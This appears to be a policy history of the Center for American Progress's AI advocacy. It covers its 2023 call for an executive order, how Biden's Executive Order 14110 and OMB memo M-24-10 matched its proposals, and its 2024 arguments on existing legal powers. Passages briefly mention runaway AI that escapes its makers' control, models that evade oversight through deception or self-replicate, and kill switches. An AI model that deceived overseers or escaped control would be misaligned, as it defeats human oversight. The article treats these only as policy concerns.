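# The Center for American Progress on AI policy, 2023 to 2025

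## The call for an executive order on AI, April to October 2023

The Center for American Progress (CAP) is a progressive policy institute in Washington. Between 2023 and 2025 it argued that the president should govern artificial intelligence with powers the office already had, while Congress decided whether to pass an AI law. It preferred that the president act by executive order, a written direction to the executive branch. President Biden signed such an order, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

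John Podesta, a former White House chief of staff, founded CAP in 2003, according to *Center for American Progress (CAP)*, a profile by InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site critical of the institute. Adam Conner and Alondra Nelson shaped CAP's AI work in 2023. Conner, the vice president for technology policy, wrote the first report. Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where she led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles for automated systems. By April 2023 she was a distinguished senior fellow at CAP, according to its press release *CAP Report Calls on Biden to Issue Executive Order*. CAP was therefore asking the White House to enforce a document that one of its own fellows had produced there.

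The Center for American Progress (CAP) takes some money from technology companies. Its 2021 donor list put Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the $100,000 to $499,999 band and Apple in the $5,000 to $49,999 band. The 2019 list put Facebook in the higher band, along with Amazon and Google. All corporate money made up less than 4 percent of CAP's 2021 budget, and CAP said that none of it paid for new research. CAP has not published donor names since early 2025, saying that the Trump administration was targeting institutions that challenged it. The gifts had no obvious effect on CAP's AI proposals. Conner wanted an investigation of how far AI developers depend on the leading cloud computing companies, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete in that business.

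### What a president can order

An executive order binds officials who answer to the president. Biden's order, published by the White House as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), states the main limits on its own reach. Agencies had to carry it out within existing law and with the money Congress had given them. It did not change their statutory powers, and it gave nobody a right to sue the government for ignoring it. Its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), so Biden "encouraged" them to act while instructing the departments to do so. An order affects private companies mostly when they sell to the government or when a statute already lets the president make demands of them. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023), published two days after the signing, described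 the order as broad but limited by the lack of federal legislation.

In Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order*, Conner said CAP would both push lawmakers to pursue legislation and press the administration to use its existing authority. An order appealed to Conner because the government could "live its values in its own usage of AI", and because Congress, by Conner's account, had passed no significant technology regulation in 25 years and would probably pass an AI law only once.

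### The case against waiting

*The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Conner, 2023), published on April 25, urged Biden to issue an executive order at once and to build it around the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

A different proposal was then getting most of the attention. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. Conner thought that a pause was unlikely because the companies were competing with one another, that it would miss many current and future harms, and that it would be unhelpful without a plan of action. The objection about missed harms is the strongest here, since Conner was writing about automated systems already in use as well as new ones, and a halt in training would leave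 the old ones running. The objection about a plan is weaker, because a pause could have included one. Nelson had put the CAP position more briefly two weeks before: "We must start to act rather than pause."

The plan, in Conner's view, already existed. OSTP had published the Blueprint in October 2022 after a year of consultation, and it rests on five principles:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
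- They should not discriminate, and their designers should build them to treat people equitably.
- People should have protection from abusive data practices and some control over data about them.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and understand how it contributes to outcomes that affect them.
- People should be able to opt out "where appropriate" and reach a human being who can fix a problem.

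The Blueprint did "not constitute binding guidance for the public or Federal agencies", and Conner said the obvious next step was to make agencies follow it.

Conner also drew on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had published in 2023. It helps organizations take trustworthiness into account when they design, develop, use and evaluate AI, and describes how they might examine its risks. The Blueprint describes what a person should be able to expect from a system, including notice and human review. An agency could finish a careful NIST assessment and still deny people either one.

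### Conner's twelve recommendations

Conner first proposed a new White House Council on AI to coordinate all of the administration's AI work, including drafting legislation for Congress. The Domestic Policy Council, the National Economic Council and OSTP would chair it together, and independent agencies would be invited to take part. Conner modeled the council on the White House Competition Council and the steering group for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing.

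Four recommendations dealt with the government's own use of AI. One would have required every federal agency to apply the Blueprint to the AI systems it used, send the new council a plan within 90 days and put the plan into effect by 2024. An order that Trump signed in December 2020 already required agencies to list their uses of AI, which gave them a starting point. A second recommendation would have required an assessment under the NIST framework, with a public summary, for every AI tool that agencies or contractors deployed. To reach contractors, Conner pointed to the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which gives the president authority over federal purchasing. The proposal covered "any AI tools they use or deploy", so a supplier would have had to assess its own hiring software as well as the product it sold to the government. The other two recommendations called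 for a report on AI for the public good, with public discussions to gather the views of the communities most affected, and for plans to use commercial AI to improve the information and service that agencies give people.

Conner conceded that there might be no general authority to regulate AI tools, and so proposed regulating them field by field. Agencies should use all their existing powers against AI violations and publish lists of those powers with plans for using them (the Trump administration had asked for such lists in 2020). They should also check whether AI in the businesses they regulate affected the enforcement of existing rules, and address any effects in future rules. Conner gave the example of a nursing home that uses AI to spot health problems or set staffing levels. This could endanger residents or violate civil rights law, even though no rule mentions AI. The last of the three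 regulatory proposals was for Biden to amend Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order on White House review of regulations, so that every new rule came with an analysis of how it applied to AI tools. If the health department proposed new civil rights protections for Medicare patients, it would have to state whether they covered the AI tools of doctors and hospitals.

Conner wanted the new AI council to draw up a national plan for job losses before they happened, working with the Labor, Commerce and Treasury secretaries and the Council of Economic Advisers. He also wanted it to investigate competition in the AI market with the Competition Council, starting with the reliance of large language models on a few cloud providers.

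The remaining two recommendations stand out in a report mostly about rights, jobs and public services. Conner asked that the National Security Council and OSTP prepare for "potentially existential threats" such as "runaway artificial general intelligence", meaning a system that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks and escapes its makers' control. As part of this preparation, officials would set out which powers the president already had and which ones Congress would need to add. Conner cited the difficulty two administrations had in acting against TikTok, which has a foreign owner, to illustrate what a president might face with a dangerous system made in the United States. Conner also recommended that the Commerce Department study how to track the hardware and models behind advanced AI. Training such models takes large clusters of specialized chips, which are physical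 equipment that a government can monitor. Conner mentioned export controls on software, security features built into chips, and the tracking and licensing of chips and large clusters as possibilities for the study.

### The demands harden

On July 7 CAP answered a White House request for views on a national AI strategy. Megan Shahi, CAP's director of technology policy, and Conner repeated the call for an immediate order and asked for the strategy by the end of the year (Shahi and Conner 2023). Many of their other proposals required action by Congress, including a specialized AI regulator, government approval before the riskiest systems went into use, and a job guarantee for workers whom AI displaced. In April Conner had wanted officials to study the president's options for dealing with dangerous systems, but now CAP wanted the president to have the technical and legal means to turn them off,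 perhaps through compulsory "kill switches" or a power to remove them temporarily from interstate commerce.

Two joint letters followed, both on CAP letterhead. On August 3 the Center for American Progress (2023) and eight other groups, among them the NAACP and the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding on agencies, contractors and grantees, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security. They also wanted it to bind state and local governments that bought automated systems with federal grants. On September 5 the Center for American Progress (2023) sent a shorter version. Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023) counted more than 60 signatories, including unions and consumer groups. The signatories asked for agency plans within 90 days, full implementation within a year, new regulations, and limits on the data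 that agencies collect.

Both letters also listed measures they considered insufficient. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues binding instructions to agencies from within the White House, was preparing guidance on government AI. The September letter said it would not be sufficient "to merely include" the Blueprint in that guidance, or to have agencies assess their tools under the NIST framework. In April Conner had presented a NIST assessment as a safeguard in its own right. By late summer the coalition still wanted the assessments but did not accept them as a substitute for binding rights.

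In an August 17 statement, *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023), Tom Quaadman of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology center objected that the administration had written the Blueprint without adequate input from those concerned, and had itself defined it as a white paper, not policy. Conner's April report and the August 3 letter, however, had already described a year of consultation with industry, academia and civil society. The Blueprint was not policy, and CAP wanted to change that. Its wording does raise a drafting problem, though, because a principle that lets people opt out "where appropriate" is hard to enforce until someone defines when opting out is appropriate.

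### What Biden signed

*Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, described the order as an attempt to balance the needs of technology companies with national security and consumer rights. The comparison below shows how Conner's twelve recommendations fared in the White House text.

| Conner's recommendation | What Biden ordered | Result |
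|---|---|---|
| White House council on AI | A White House AI Council, with the deputy chief of staff for policy in the chair | Adopted |
| Blueprint binding on agencies' own AI | Minimum practices, partly from the Blueprint, for uses that affect rights or safety | In part |
| NIST assessment of all agency and contractor AI, with public summaries | Minimum practices, partly from the NIST framework; no general duty to assess | In part |
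| Use of all existing powers, with public lists and plans | Instructions to civil rights offices, encouragement for independent regulators; no lists | In part |
| Review of AI's effect on enforcement and future rules | Separate tasks for departments such as health and housing; no general review | In part |
| AI analysis in every new regulation | Nothing | Absent |
| National plan on job losses | Reports on labor-market effects and on help for displaced workers | In part |
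| Competition Council inquiry into the AI market | A general instruction to promote competition; no role for the Competition Council | In part |
| Preparation for dangerous systems | Company reports on powerful models, weapons-risk studies, a national security memorandum | In part |
| Report on AI for the public good | Nothing equivalent; a report on AI in scientific research comes closest | Absent |
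| Plans for commercial AI in public services | Easier access to commercial AI; advice against broad bans on generative AI | In part |
| Study of tracking chips and computing clusters | Compulsory reporting of large clusters; nothing on tracking chips | Adopted, in stronger form |

The last row is the only one where Biden clearly went further than CAP had proposed. Conner had asked for a study, but Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to make owners of large computing clusters tell the Commerce Department where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. Until the department set its own threshold, this applied to clusters in a single data center with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast internal networking. Companies also had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total, or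 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These reports had to cover training plans, the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the results of adversarial safety tests.

These provisions partly cover the "runaway" system Conner described. The models of concern included any that could evade human control through deception, and until NIST issued guidance on testing, companies had to report test results on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". But the order did not assign anyone to work out what a president could lawfully do about a dangerous domestic system. The secretary of homeland security was to recommend ways to oversee models that might help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The national security memorandum covered the government's own military and intelligence AI and adversaries' AI. Officials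 could therefore learn of alarming test results from a company's model without having the list of options Conner had wanted ready for them.

On the Blueprint, Biden took an approach that the coalition had rejected eight weeks earlier. He told OMB to issue guidance within 150 days requiring safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The safeguards were to include, "where appropriate", public consultation, checks on data quality, action against discrimination, notice, continuous monitoring, and human review of adverse decisions. The guidance would not cover AI in national security systems, against the coalition's express wish.

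Yet the result was closer to the demand than the September letter would suggest. Agencies had to follow OMB guidance, and a named practice such as notice is easier to check than a principle. Four of the five principles, all except data privacy, have a recognizable counterpart in the list. Biden dealt with privacy in a separate part of the order, mostly through reviews and research, and without the limits on data collection that the coalition had sought.

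The order was more lenient toward contractors than Conner had proposed. It moved toward extending the safeguards to AI that the government buys by telling OMB to find a way to make purchase contracts comply with them. For AI that contractors use in their own businesses, it promised Labor Department guidance on hiring discrimination but required no assessments.

### CAP's reaction and the question of credit

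On the day of the signing, the Center for American Progress (CAP) said the order included many of the principles it had called for since April, among them an approach that "encompasses the framework of the 2022 AI Bill of Rights". "Encompasses" is a looser standard than "binding", the word CAP had used all summer. The statement did not mention the security exemption. Nelson praised the administration for acting "within the full range of its authority" and added that only Congress could provide some important guardrails, including privacy protections.

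Nelson also said the order "ensures that consumers know when AI systems are in use" through watermarking and similar methods, which overstates what it does. Biden ordered a report and guidance on such tools and directed OMB to have agencies label official government content, but he did not require private companies to watermark anything.

Some of CAP's partners were warier of the order. Common Dreams quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who called it a vital step to "begin the long process" of regulation. Demand Progress promised to work for rules with "teeth" on corporate consolidation and on military and police uses of AI. Both groups had signed the September letter.

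CAP's claim that the order contained much of what it had asked for is fair. It is much harder to show that CAP's requests were the reason, because many others were asking too. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights had led a June letter from more than 60 civil rights groups, which Shahi and Conner cited as support for a binding Blueprint. The American Civil Liberties Union wrote to Vice President Harris on August 3, the date of the first CAP-led letter, in *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023). The National Urban League sent a letter five days later. The government's own National AI Advisory Committee had recommended that agencies use the NIST framework or something like it. Senator Maria Cantwell credited that committee, not CAP, in her office's *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023).

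The Blueprint makes it even harder to attribute the order's contents to CAP. It was a White House document, so officials who drew on it may have been following their own earlier work. The two recommendations that Biden adopted most fully were also not unique to CAP. Presidents often set up councils, and Conner credited other experts with the idea of tracking chips and clusters. If the drafters had worked from Conner's report, the order might have included some of its more distinctive ideas, such as the amendment to Executive Order 12866 or the inquiry by the Competition Council. It did not, although lawyers could have removed them during drafting.

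The evidence that CAP reached people close to the decision is stronger. Both joint letters list Neera Tanden, a former CAP president and by then Biden's domestic policy adviser, among the officials copied. In October a group of Democratic lawmakers sent Biden a letter asking him to make the Blueprint's principles binding on federal agencies, and its footnotes cite the CAP-led letter of September (Senator Markey's office, 2023). That citation shows an effect on Congress. For the White House, the public record shows that CAP had access and that the order partly matched its proposals, but not who persuaded whom.

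## Comments on the rules for the government's own AI, December 2023 to March 2024

Biden's order left OMB to write the safeguards for government AI. OMB published draft guidance on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and took comments until December 5. CAP and its allies had wanted more than guidance, but the guidance was now the most direct route to binding rules, so CAP turned to closing the gaps in the draft.

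### How the draft worked

OMB director Shalanda Young defined two categories of AI in the draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. AI was rights-impacting if its output "serves as a basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if it could "meaningfully impact" the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

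The definitions were broad and open to dispute, and Young added two lists of uses that OMB would presume met them. The safety list included AI that controls or meaningfully influences electrical grids, vehicles or access to government buildings. The rights list included facial matching by police, tenant screening, hiring, credit scoring and child custody. Agencies also had to check their unlisted uses against the definitions.

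Agencies had to follow eight minimum practices for AI in either category, and six more for rights-impacting AI. An agency that had not put the required practices in place for a system by August 1, 2024 had to stop using it. Young exempted the intelligence agencies and AI inside national security systems.

Suppose an agency uses a model to score disability claims and flag those it should probably deny. Eligibility for government benefits was on the rights list, so all fourteen practices would apply. The agency would first write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, such as shorter waits, the risks and the quality of the data. It would test the model in realistic conditions, and an office not involved in developing it would review the results. The agency would check whether the model performed worse for some demographic groups, and consult people who claim the benefit. Once the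 model was running, the agency would have to train its staff, monitor the results and repeat the tests at least once a year. It would tell claimants when AI had influenced a denial, and they could appeal to a person. Where practicable, they could opt out and have a person handle the claim.

The draft required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer to oversee its AI, and that officer could exempt the model from some or all of these requirements in two ways. The officer could determine that the model did not meet the definition of rights-impacting AI, perhaps because it only set the order in which examiners read the files. None of the fourteen practices would then apply. Or the officer could waive particular practices, such as the opt-out, after finding that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".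 Both decisions required a written risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days. The officer had to coordinate with other officials but did not need anyone's approval.

### What CAP asked for

The Center for American Progress (2023) filed its comments, signed by Conner, on the last day of the comment period. It gave its strongest praise to the lists of presumed uses, which it described as the first American roadmap to the situations where AI could do the most harm. It found that the draft applied three of the Blueprint's five principles but needed to do more on the other two, notice and data privacy.

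Young had proposed that an entry in an agency's public inventory of AI uses should count as notice to the public. CAP objected that people would have to know the inventory existed and search it, and that agencies tended to publish theirs as one large PDF or spreadsheet. It wanted agencies to tell people in real time that they were dealing with an AI system, with a link to that system's own entry. On privacy, CAP asked for limits on what agencies collect and how long they keep it. It suggested borrowing the standards in the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from the previous Congress that had not become law. OMB would have applied those standards to the government by memorandum, in line with CAP's broader strategy of using executive action where Congress had not legislated.

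CAP's sharpest criticism concerned the chief AI officer's power to find that AI used for a listed purpose fell outside the definitions. CAP could hardly imagine how that might be the case, and it feared that the power could exempt "vast swathes" of AI. It asked OMB to spell out when officers could use this power and to set a very high bar for waivers. It also wanted a process for taking either kind of decision to the deputy secretary, usually an agency's second-ranking official, and it wanted agencies to publish the decisions. CAP did not specify who could start such a review. A claimant outside the agency would have the most reason to start one but would be the least likely to hear of the decision in time.

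Amos Toh, a lawyer, wanted a firmer limit. Toh told Federal News Network that some practices, such as the impact assessment, should never be waived, even in an emergency. A ban on such waivers would protect claimants better than an appeal that nobody brings. But it would change less than it first appears, because an officer who waived the impact assessment would still have had to assess the system's risks in writing to justify the waiver.

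CAP also noticed a gap in the duty to stop using AI. An agency had to complete an impact assessment, but the draft required it to reject the system only if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. An agency could complete the assessment even if it recorded that its data were poor. CAP wanted agencies to reject any system that failed one of the assessment's three parts (purpose, risk or data) or did not satisfy the independent reviewers.

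CAP wanted a process for adding uses to the lists as the technology changed, with a way for the public to propose them. It asked OMB to expand the employment entry to include AI that affects union membership and workplace organizing. It also asked for new entries on effects on people with disabilities and on the administration of democratic processes, including voter registration and public comments to agencies. The draft already covered election integrity, but as a matter of safety.

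CAP's most practical point was about the generative AI that Microsoft and Google had announced for the office suites almost every agency already used. Young's advice on buying generative AI dealt with future contracts, but these features could arrive as updates under existing ones. CAP wanted OMB to require federal guidance before agencies switched them on widely. It also asked OMB to make clear that the memorandum covered contractors and federal grants, especially grants to state and local governments. Finally, it asked OMB to have agencies list their powers to regulate AI.

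Other groups also supported most of these requests. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* combined the requests of nine organizations, including CAP, and cited the comments behind each one. It cites four groups' comments for the extension to federally funded programs, and more than one source for the requests on privacy, disability and union activity. It cites only CAP's comments for the requests on generative AI in office software, on clarifying that contractors were covered, and on listing regulatory powers. The joint list does not include the appeal to the deputy secretary.

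CAP had opposed a national security exemption in August but did not raise the matter in its own comments. The joint list in December still included a request that OMB reconsider the exemption, but cited the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center for Justice and two other groups for it.

### The argument about burden

CAP worried that officers would grant too many exemptions, but other commenters expected them to grant too few. Daniel Ho, Jennifer Pahlka and others made the second argument in detail in a letter (Stanford RegLab, 2023). Ho directs the lab, which works with government agencies on data science, and Pahlka is a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States. All the signers wrote in their individual capacity.

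They supported the draft overall but thought it treated very different tools alike. The rights list covered decisions about "government benefits or services", a phrase OMB had not defined. Taken literally, it could include campsite permits and the price a postal clerk charges for a package. The Postal Service has used machines to read digits since 1965, and it could not run the mail if each sender could opt out. Many uses of AI in benefit offices are similar, such as digitizing paper files or searching medical records for evidence, and a person still decides the claim.

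An officer could exempt such tools, but the signers doubted that many would, because officials who waive a requirement risk scrutiny or sanctions. They also pointed to the harm of leaving old systems in place. By their figures, 44 percent of human decisions on eligibility for food assistance contained errors. States paid 97 percent of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but less than 60 percent when applications surged.

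SIIA, a software trade group of nearly 400 companies, had similar complaints. Its *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023) said OMB's definitions were broader than those in the European Union's AI Act and covered "virtually all applications". SIIA wanted some practices to be recommendations unless the risk was high. It called independent evaluation extremely burdensome and preferred that agencies assess most systems themselves. It also warned that notice and opt-out rights would undermine fraud detection.

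In its comments, CAP said OMB should ignore any complaints about burden or lost innovation. It reasoned that the rules bound only the government, its contractors and its grantees, and only where AI could affect safety or rights. It also argued that the government has great power over people, who have less recourse against it than against a company.

This is a fair reply to a software vendor, who can decline to sell to the government. It does not answer the Stanford objection that the burden falls on the agency and then on the claimant waiting for a decision. CAP also assumed that the rules would cover grantees. The draft did not mention them, and later in the same comments CAP asked OMB to make sure that grants were covered.

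### What OMB changed

Young (2024) issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, under the same title on March 28, 2024, the deadline in Biden's order. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), published the same day, reported 208 submissions and explained which suggestions OMB had adopted. The table compares CAP's main requests with the final text.

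| CAP's request | M-24-10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct notice to people dealing with an AI system | "Reasonable and timely notice", with direct access to any public documentation | Largely adopted |
| Data privacy rules | No new rules | Absent |
| Appeal to the deputy secretary | No appeal | Absent |
| Publication of determinations and waivers | Public summary of each, with reasons; yearly certification | Adopted, with legal exceptions |
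| Duty to stop if AI fails any part of its assessment | Still tied to the balance of benefits and risks | Absent |
| Process for adding presumed uses | No special process; lists moved to an appendix | Absent |
| Union activity, disability and democratic processes on the rights list | "Reasonable accommodation" added under employment; labor language elsewhere | In part |
| Guidance before wide use of generative AI in office software | No such requirement | Absent |
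| Coverage of contractors and grantees | AI used on an agency's behalf, as in the draft; grants out of scope | In part |

OMB declined to write a uniform notice rule because government decisions vary too much, but the new duty still gives CAP most of what it wanted. CAP got less on explanations. The draft had "strongly encouraged" agencies to explain decisions that AI influenced, while M-24-10 tells them to meet any existing obligations to explain them. OMB's response does not address CAP's request for privacy rules. M-24-10 leaves existing privacy policy in place, and its definition of AI risk excludes the privacy of the data that go into a system.

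The officers kept their discretion, but they now had to make determinations and waivers personally, track them centrally and certify each year that they were still valid. OMB offered the public summaries and yearly certification of waivers in response to commenters who thought that officers had too much discretion. A disputed waiver could come up at the agency's AI governance board, which the deputy secretary would chair, with the chief AI officer as vice chair. But nobody had a right to bring one there, and M-24-10 created no rights for the public. Young also let officers waive the opt-out in two new cases, when a human alternative would be less fair and when it would impose undue hardship on the agency.

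OMB thought a process for adding uses was unnecessary because it could already update its memoranda and the underlying statutes required periodic updates. It moved the lists to an appendix to make them easier to revise. But M-24-10 dropped a provision in the draft that encouraged agencies to draw up their own lists, which would have been another way to keep up with new uses.

The labor language directed agencies to meet their collective bargaining obligations and listed federal unions among those they might consult. This protects government employees when their own agency adopts AI. CAP had instead asked for a presumption that AI affects rights whenever it influences decisions about union activity.

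For grants, OMB pointed to Biden's order and the two statutes behind M-24-10 (the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act), all of which concern agencies' own use of AI. It only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting criteria for grants. CAP returned to the issue in June 2024. The strongest power in the memorandum was to order agencies to stop using noncompliant AI. When one commenter doubted that OMB had this power, OMB cited the same two statutes and its older authority over federal information technology.

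Many commenters had called the August deadline too aggressive, and OMB moved it to December 1, 2024. Agencies could ask for up to one more year for a system that could not feasibly comply by then.

None of the three requests that the joint list attributed to CAP alone produced a visible change. CAP did win changes on notice and on publishing waivers, but other groups had sought those too. The final wording more closely matched proposals from critics who considered the rules burdensome. The Stanford letter had proposed that AI should count as rights-impacting only if its output was "the principal basis" for a decision, and M-24-10 says "a principal basis". The letter also asked OMB to let agencies use their existing appeals for AI decisions, and OMB agreed. SIIA got an exception to the opt-out for AI used solely to detect fraud, though the independent evaluation requirement stayed.

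The new definition affects the loophole CAP had identified. If examiners routinely deny the disability claims that the model scores badly, the score is a principal basis for the decision and the practices apply. If they read the whole file and treat the score as one item among several, the officer has a much better case for exempting the model than under the draft, where any "basis" was enough for the practices to apply. That case depends on how far examiners rely on the score. People tend to defer to automated suggestions, and M-24-10 requires agencies to train staff against this. But the training is one of the minimum practices, so an agency that exempts the model does not have to provide it.

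## The case for using existing laws, June 2024

M-24-10 dealt with the government's own AI. Biden's order had given regulators scattered tasks on the AI that employers, lenders and landlords use, but had not directed them to identify the powers they held over it. In June 2024 CAP and Governing for Impact (GFI), a regulatory policy organization, tried to identify those powers for part of the government in *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*. The paper makes more than 80 recommendations in five chapters, which cover the White House, the Labor Department, the Education Department, housing regulators and financial regulators. The FTC has no chapter, partly because it was already applying its powers to AI.

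The two groups offered options for discussion and conceded that some "may not be worth pursuing". Rachael Klarman, GFI's executive director, was less cautious. She called the report "a blueprint for taking swift and far-reaching actions" in the Center for American Progress' press release, *CAP and GFI Detail Untapped Executive Authority To Regulate AI*.

### The missing lists

In February 2019, President Trump ordered agencies to review their authority over AI. OMB director Russell Vought told them how in November 2020, in memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. Each agency had to submit a plan listing the statutes that let it regulate AI, the AI-related information it collected from businesses, and any rules it was considering. The plans were due on May 17, 2021, four months after Biden took office.

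Vought's purpose was nearly the opposite of CAP's. He wanted agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", and asked them to list their powers and any regulatory barriers to AI. But the lists of powers would be just as useful to officials who wanted to use them.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched for plans from 41 agencies that probably had to publish them and found five by November 2022. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) identified 11 relevant statutes and more than 30 collections of information. CAP and GFI wrote that HHS appeared to be the only agency to respond in detail, but Lawrence and colleagues also found some detail in the plans from the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency. The departments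 of Transportation, Commerce and Homeland Security published no plans.

In April and December 2023, CAP had asked the White House to revive the lists. In June 2024 it asked again, proposing a presidential memorandum that would require agencies to finish them and explain how they would use the powers they found.

CAP also revised two earlier requests. Conner had wanted an AI analysis in every new regulation, but CAP now asked for a "brief assessment" only in significant ones. On grants, OMB had replied in March that the statutes behind M-24-10 covered only agencies' own use of AI. CAP's new proposal relied on other statutes, which let OMB set government-wide policy on financial management and grant agreements. OMB could use them to add AI risk to agencies' checks before awarding money, and could urge agencies to attach conditions where the law funding a grant allowed it.

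### Demanding information from AI developers

Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report on powerful new models. In the White House chapter of *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues argued that the act allowed much more. They started with section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555), which lets the president require reports from "any person" and inspect that person's records and property. The president may use these powers either to administer or enforce the act or to study whether American industry can support the national defense.

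The argument then depends on the act's definition of "national defense", which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The act defines this as systems so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Shaw and colleagues concluded that the power covers at least any AI application that seriously threatens basic services such as the electrical grid, the wider economy or public health. The act doesn't limit this power to future models, so the president could also ask about models already on the market. The president could also go beyond the subjects in Biden's order, which included training and safety tests.

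The broad definition does not fully support the argument. The second purpose concerns what industry can do for the national defense, which is a different question from whether a model endangers the water supply. The first purpose has no such limit, but officials relying on it would have to explain which part of the act they were administering.

Critics had raised a similar objection to Biden's narrower use of the act. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, testified to a House subcommittee in March 2024. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that the act is meant to increase the supply of what the country needs for its defense, and that reporting duties would, if anything, discourage production. He also argued that a president could not use a general reference to the act to regulate a subject Congress was actively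 considering, and that an emergency power did not suit a situation with no identifiable emergency and no end date. In a U.S. House hearing record, a South Carolina lawmaker called this use of the act "quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general.

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* for the Institute for Law & AI, considered the worry about presidential power legitimate but the legal objection weak. The text does not restrict the act to stimulating defense production, and presidents of both parties have used it for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock accepted that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, and that continuous reporting was new.

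That history supports part of CAP's proposal, because a one-time demand for information about existing models would resemble past practice more than Biden's permanent reporting system did. Commerce had sent AI companies a one-time survey on January 26, 2024, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024).

Presidents with other aims can also read the act broadly. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make the AI developer Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the technology be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Compelling a company to provide a product is a much greater power than the one CAP discussed, but both proposals stretch a law about industrial supply to cover AI. CAP's chapter does not consider what an administration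 hostile to AI safeguards might do with the act.

### Conditions for government contractors

Companies with federal contracts employ about one in five American workers. Biden's order had promised these companies guidance on discrimination when hiring with AI, but Shaw and colleagues wanted binding rules for the AI that contractors use to manage their staff. Contractors would have to test these systems before using them, monitor them afterward and tell employees about them. The rules would also restrict work quotas and protect employees' privacy.

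The legal basis was the 1949 procurement law that Conner had cited in April 2023. It lets the president set policies the president "considers necessary" for economical and efficient purchasing. Courts have asked for a link between these policies and that goal, and the dispute is over how close the link must be.

The main precedent for the proposed AI rules was *Chamber of Commerce v. Napolitano*. President George W. Bush had required contractors to check the immigration status of certain new hires with E-Verify, a federal database system. Bush reasoned that contractors with fewer undocumented workers would face fewer enforcement actions and so be more dependable suppliers. A federal district court upheld the requirement because it found this explanation "reasonable and rational", and it did not require Bush to provide evidence. The argument for AI rules has the same form. Biased hiring software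 can increase staff turnover and expose a contractor to lawsuits, and constant electronic monitoring can cause stress and mistakes. The government pays for some of these problems, so rules that prevent them make purchasing more efficient.

Biden had recently suffered two defeats under the same law. Three federal appeals courts had blocked the order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. One of them, the Fifth Circuit, relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. The court found no clear authority to regulate the conduct of contractors' employees. Shaw and colleagues replied that AI rules would bind only the employers.

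In the other defeat, a Texas district court blocked a $15 minimum wage for federal contract work in three states. The paper argued that AI rules would cost contractors far less than an immediate pay rise, and that checking the quality of AI systems was like an ordinary purchasing decision. It could also cite a newer Tenth Circuit ruling, which upheld the minimum wage for seasonal recreation workers and described the required link as lenient.

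These replies work better for some of the proposed rules than for others. A duty to test software before use looks like quality control, but limits on quotas and the pace of work do not, and they could cost a warehouse operator a great deal. The distinction between employers and employees addresses only the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, and two other appeals courts had also blocked the vaccine order. The government does not buy the scheduling software that a contractor uses on its own staff, which is a problem if judges adopt the Texas court's view that the law is mainly about buying and selling goods.

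### Emergency powers and a plan for using them

In April 2023 Conner had asked officials to work out what a president could do about a dangerous AI system made in the United States. The White House chapter offers possible answers, the boldest of which involves the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). A president who declares a national emergency under this law can "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" a wide range of international transactions and freeze foreign assets. The threat must be unusual and extraordinary and have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States".

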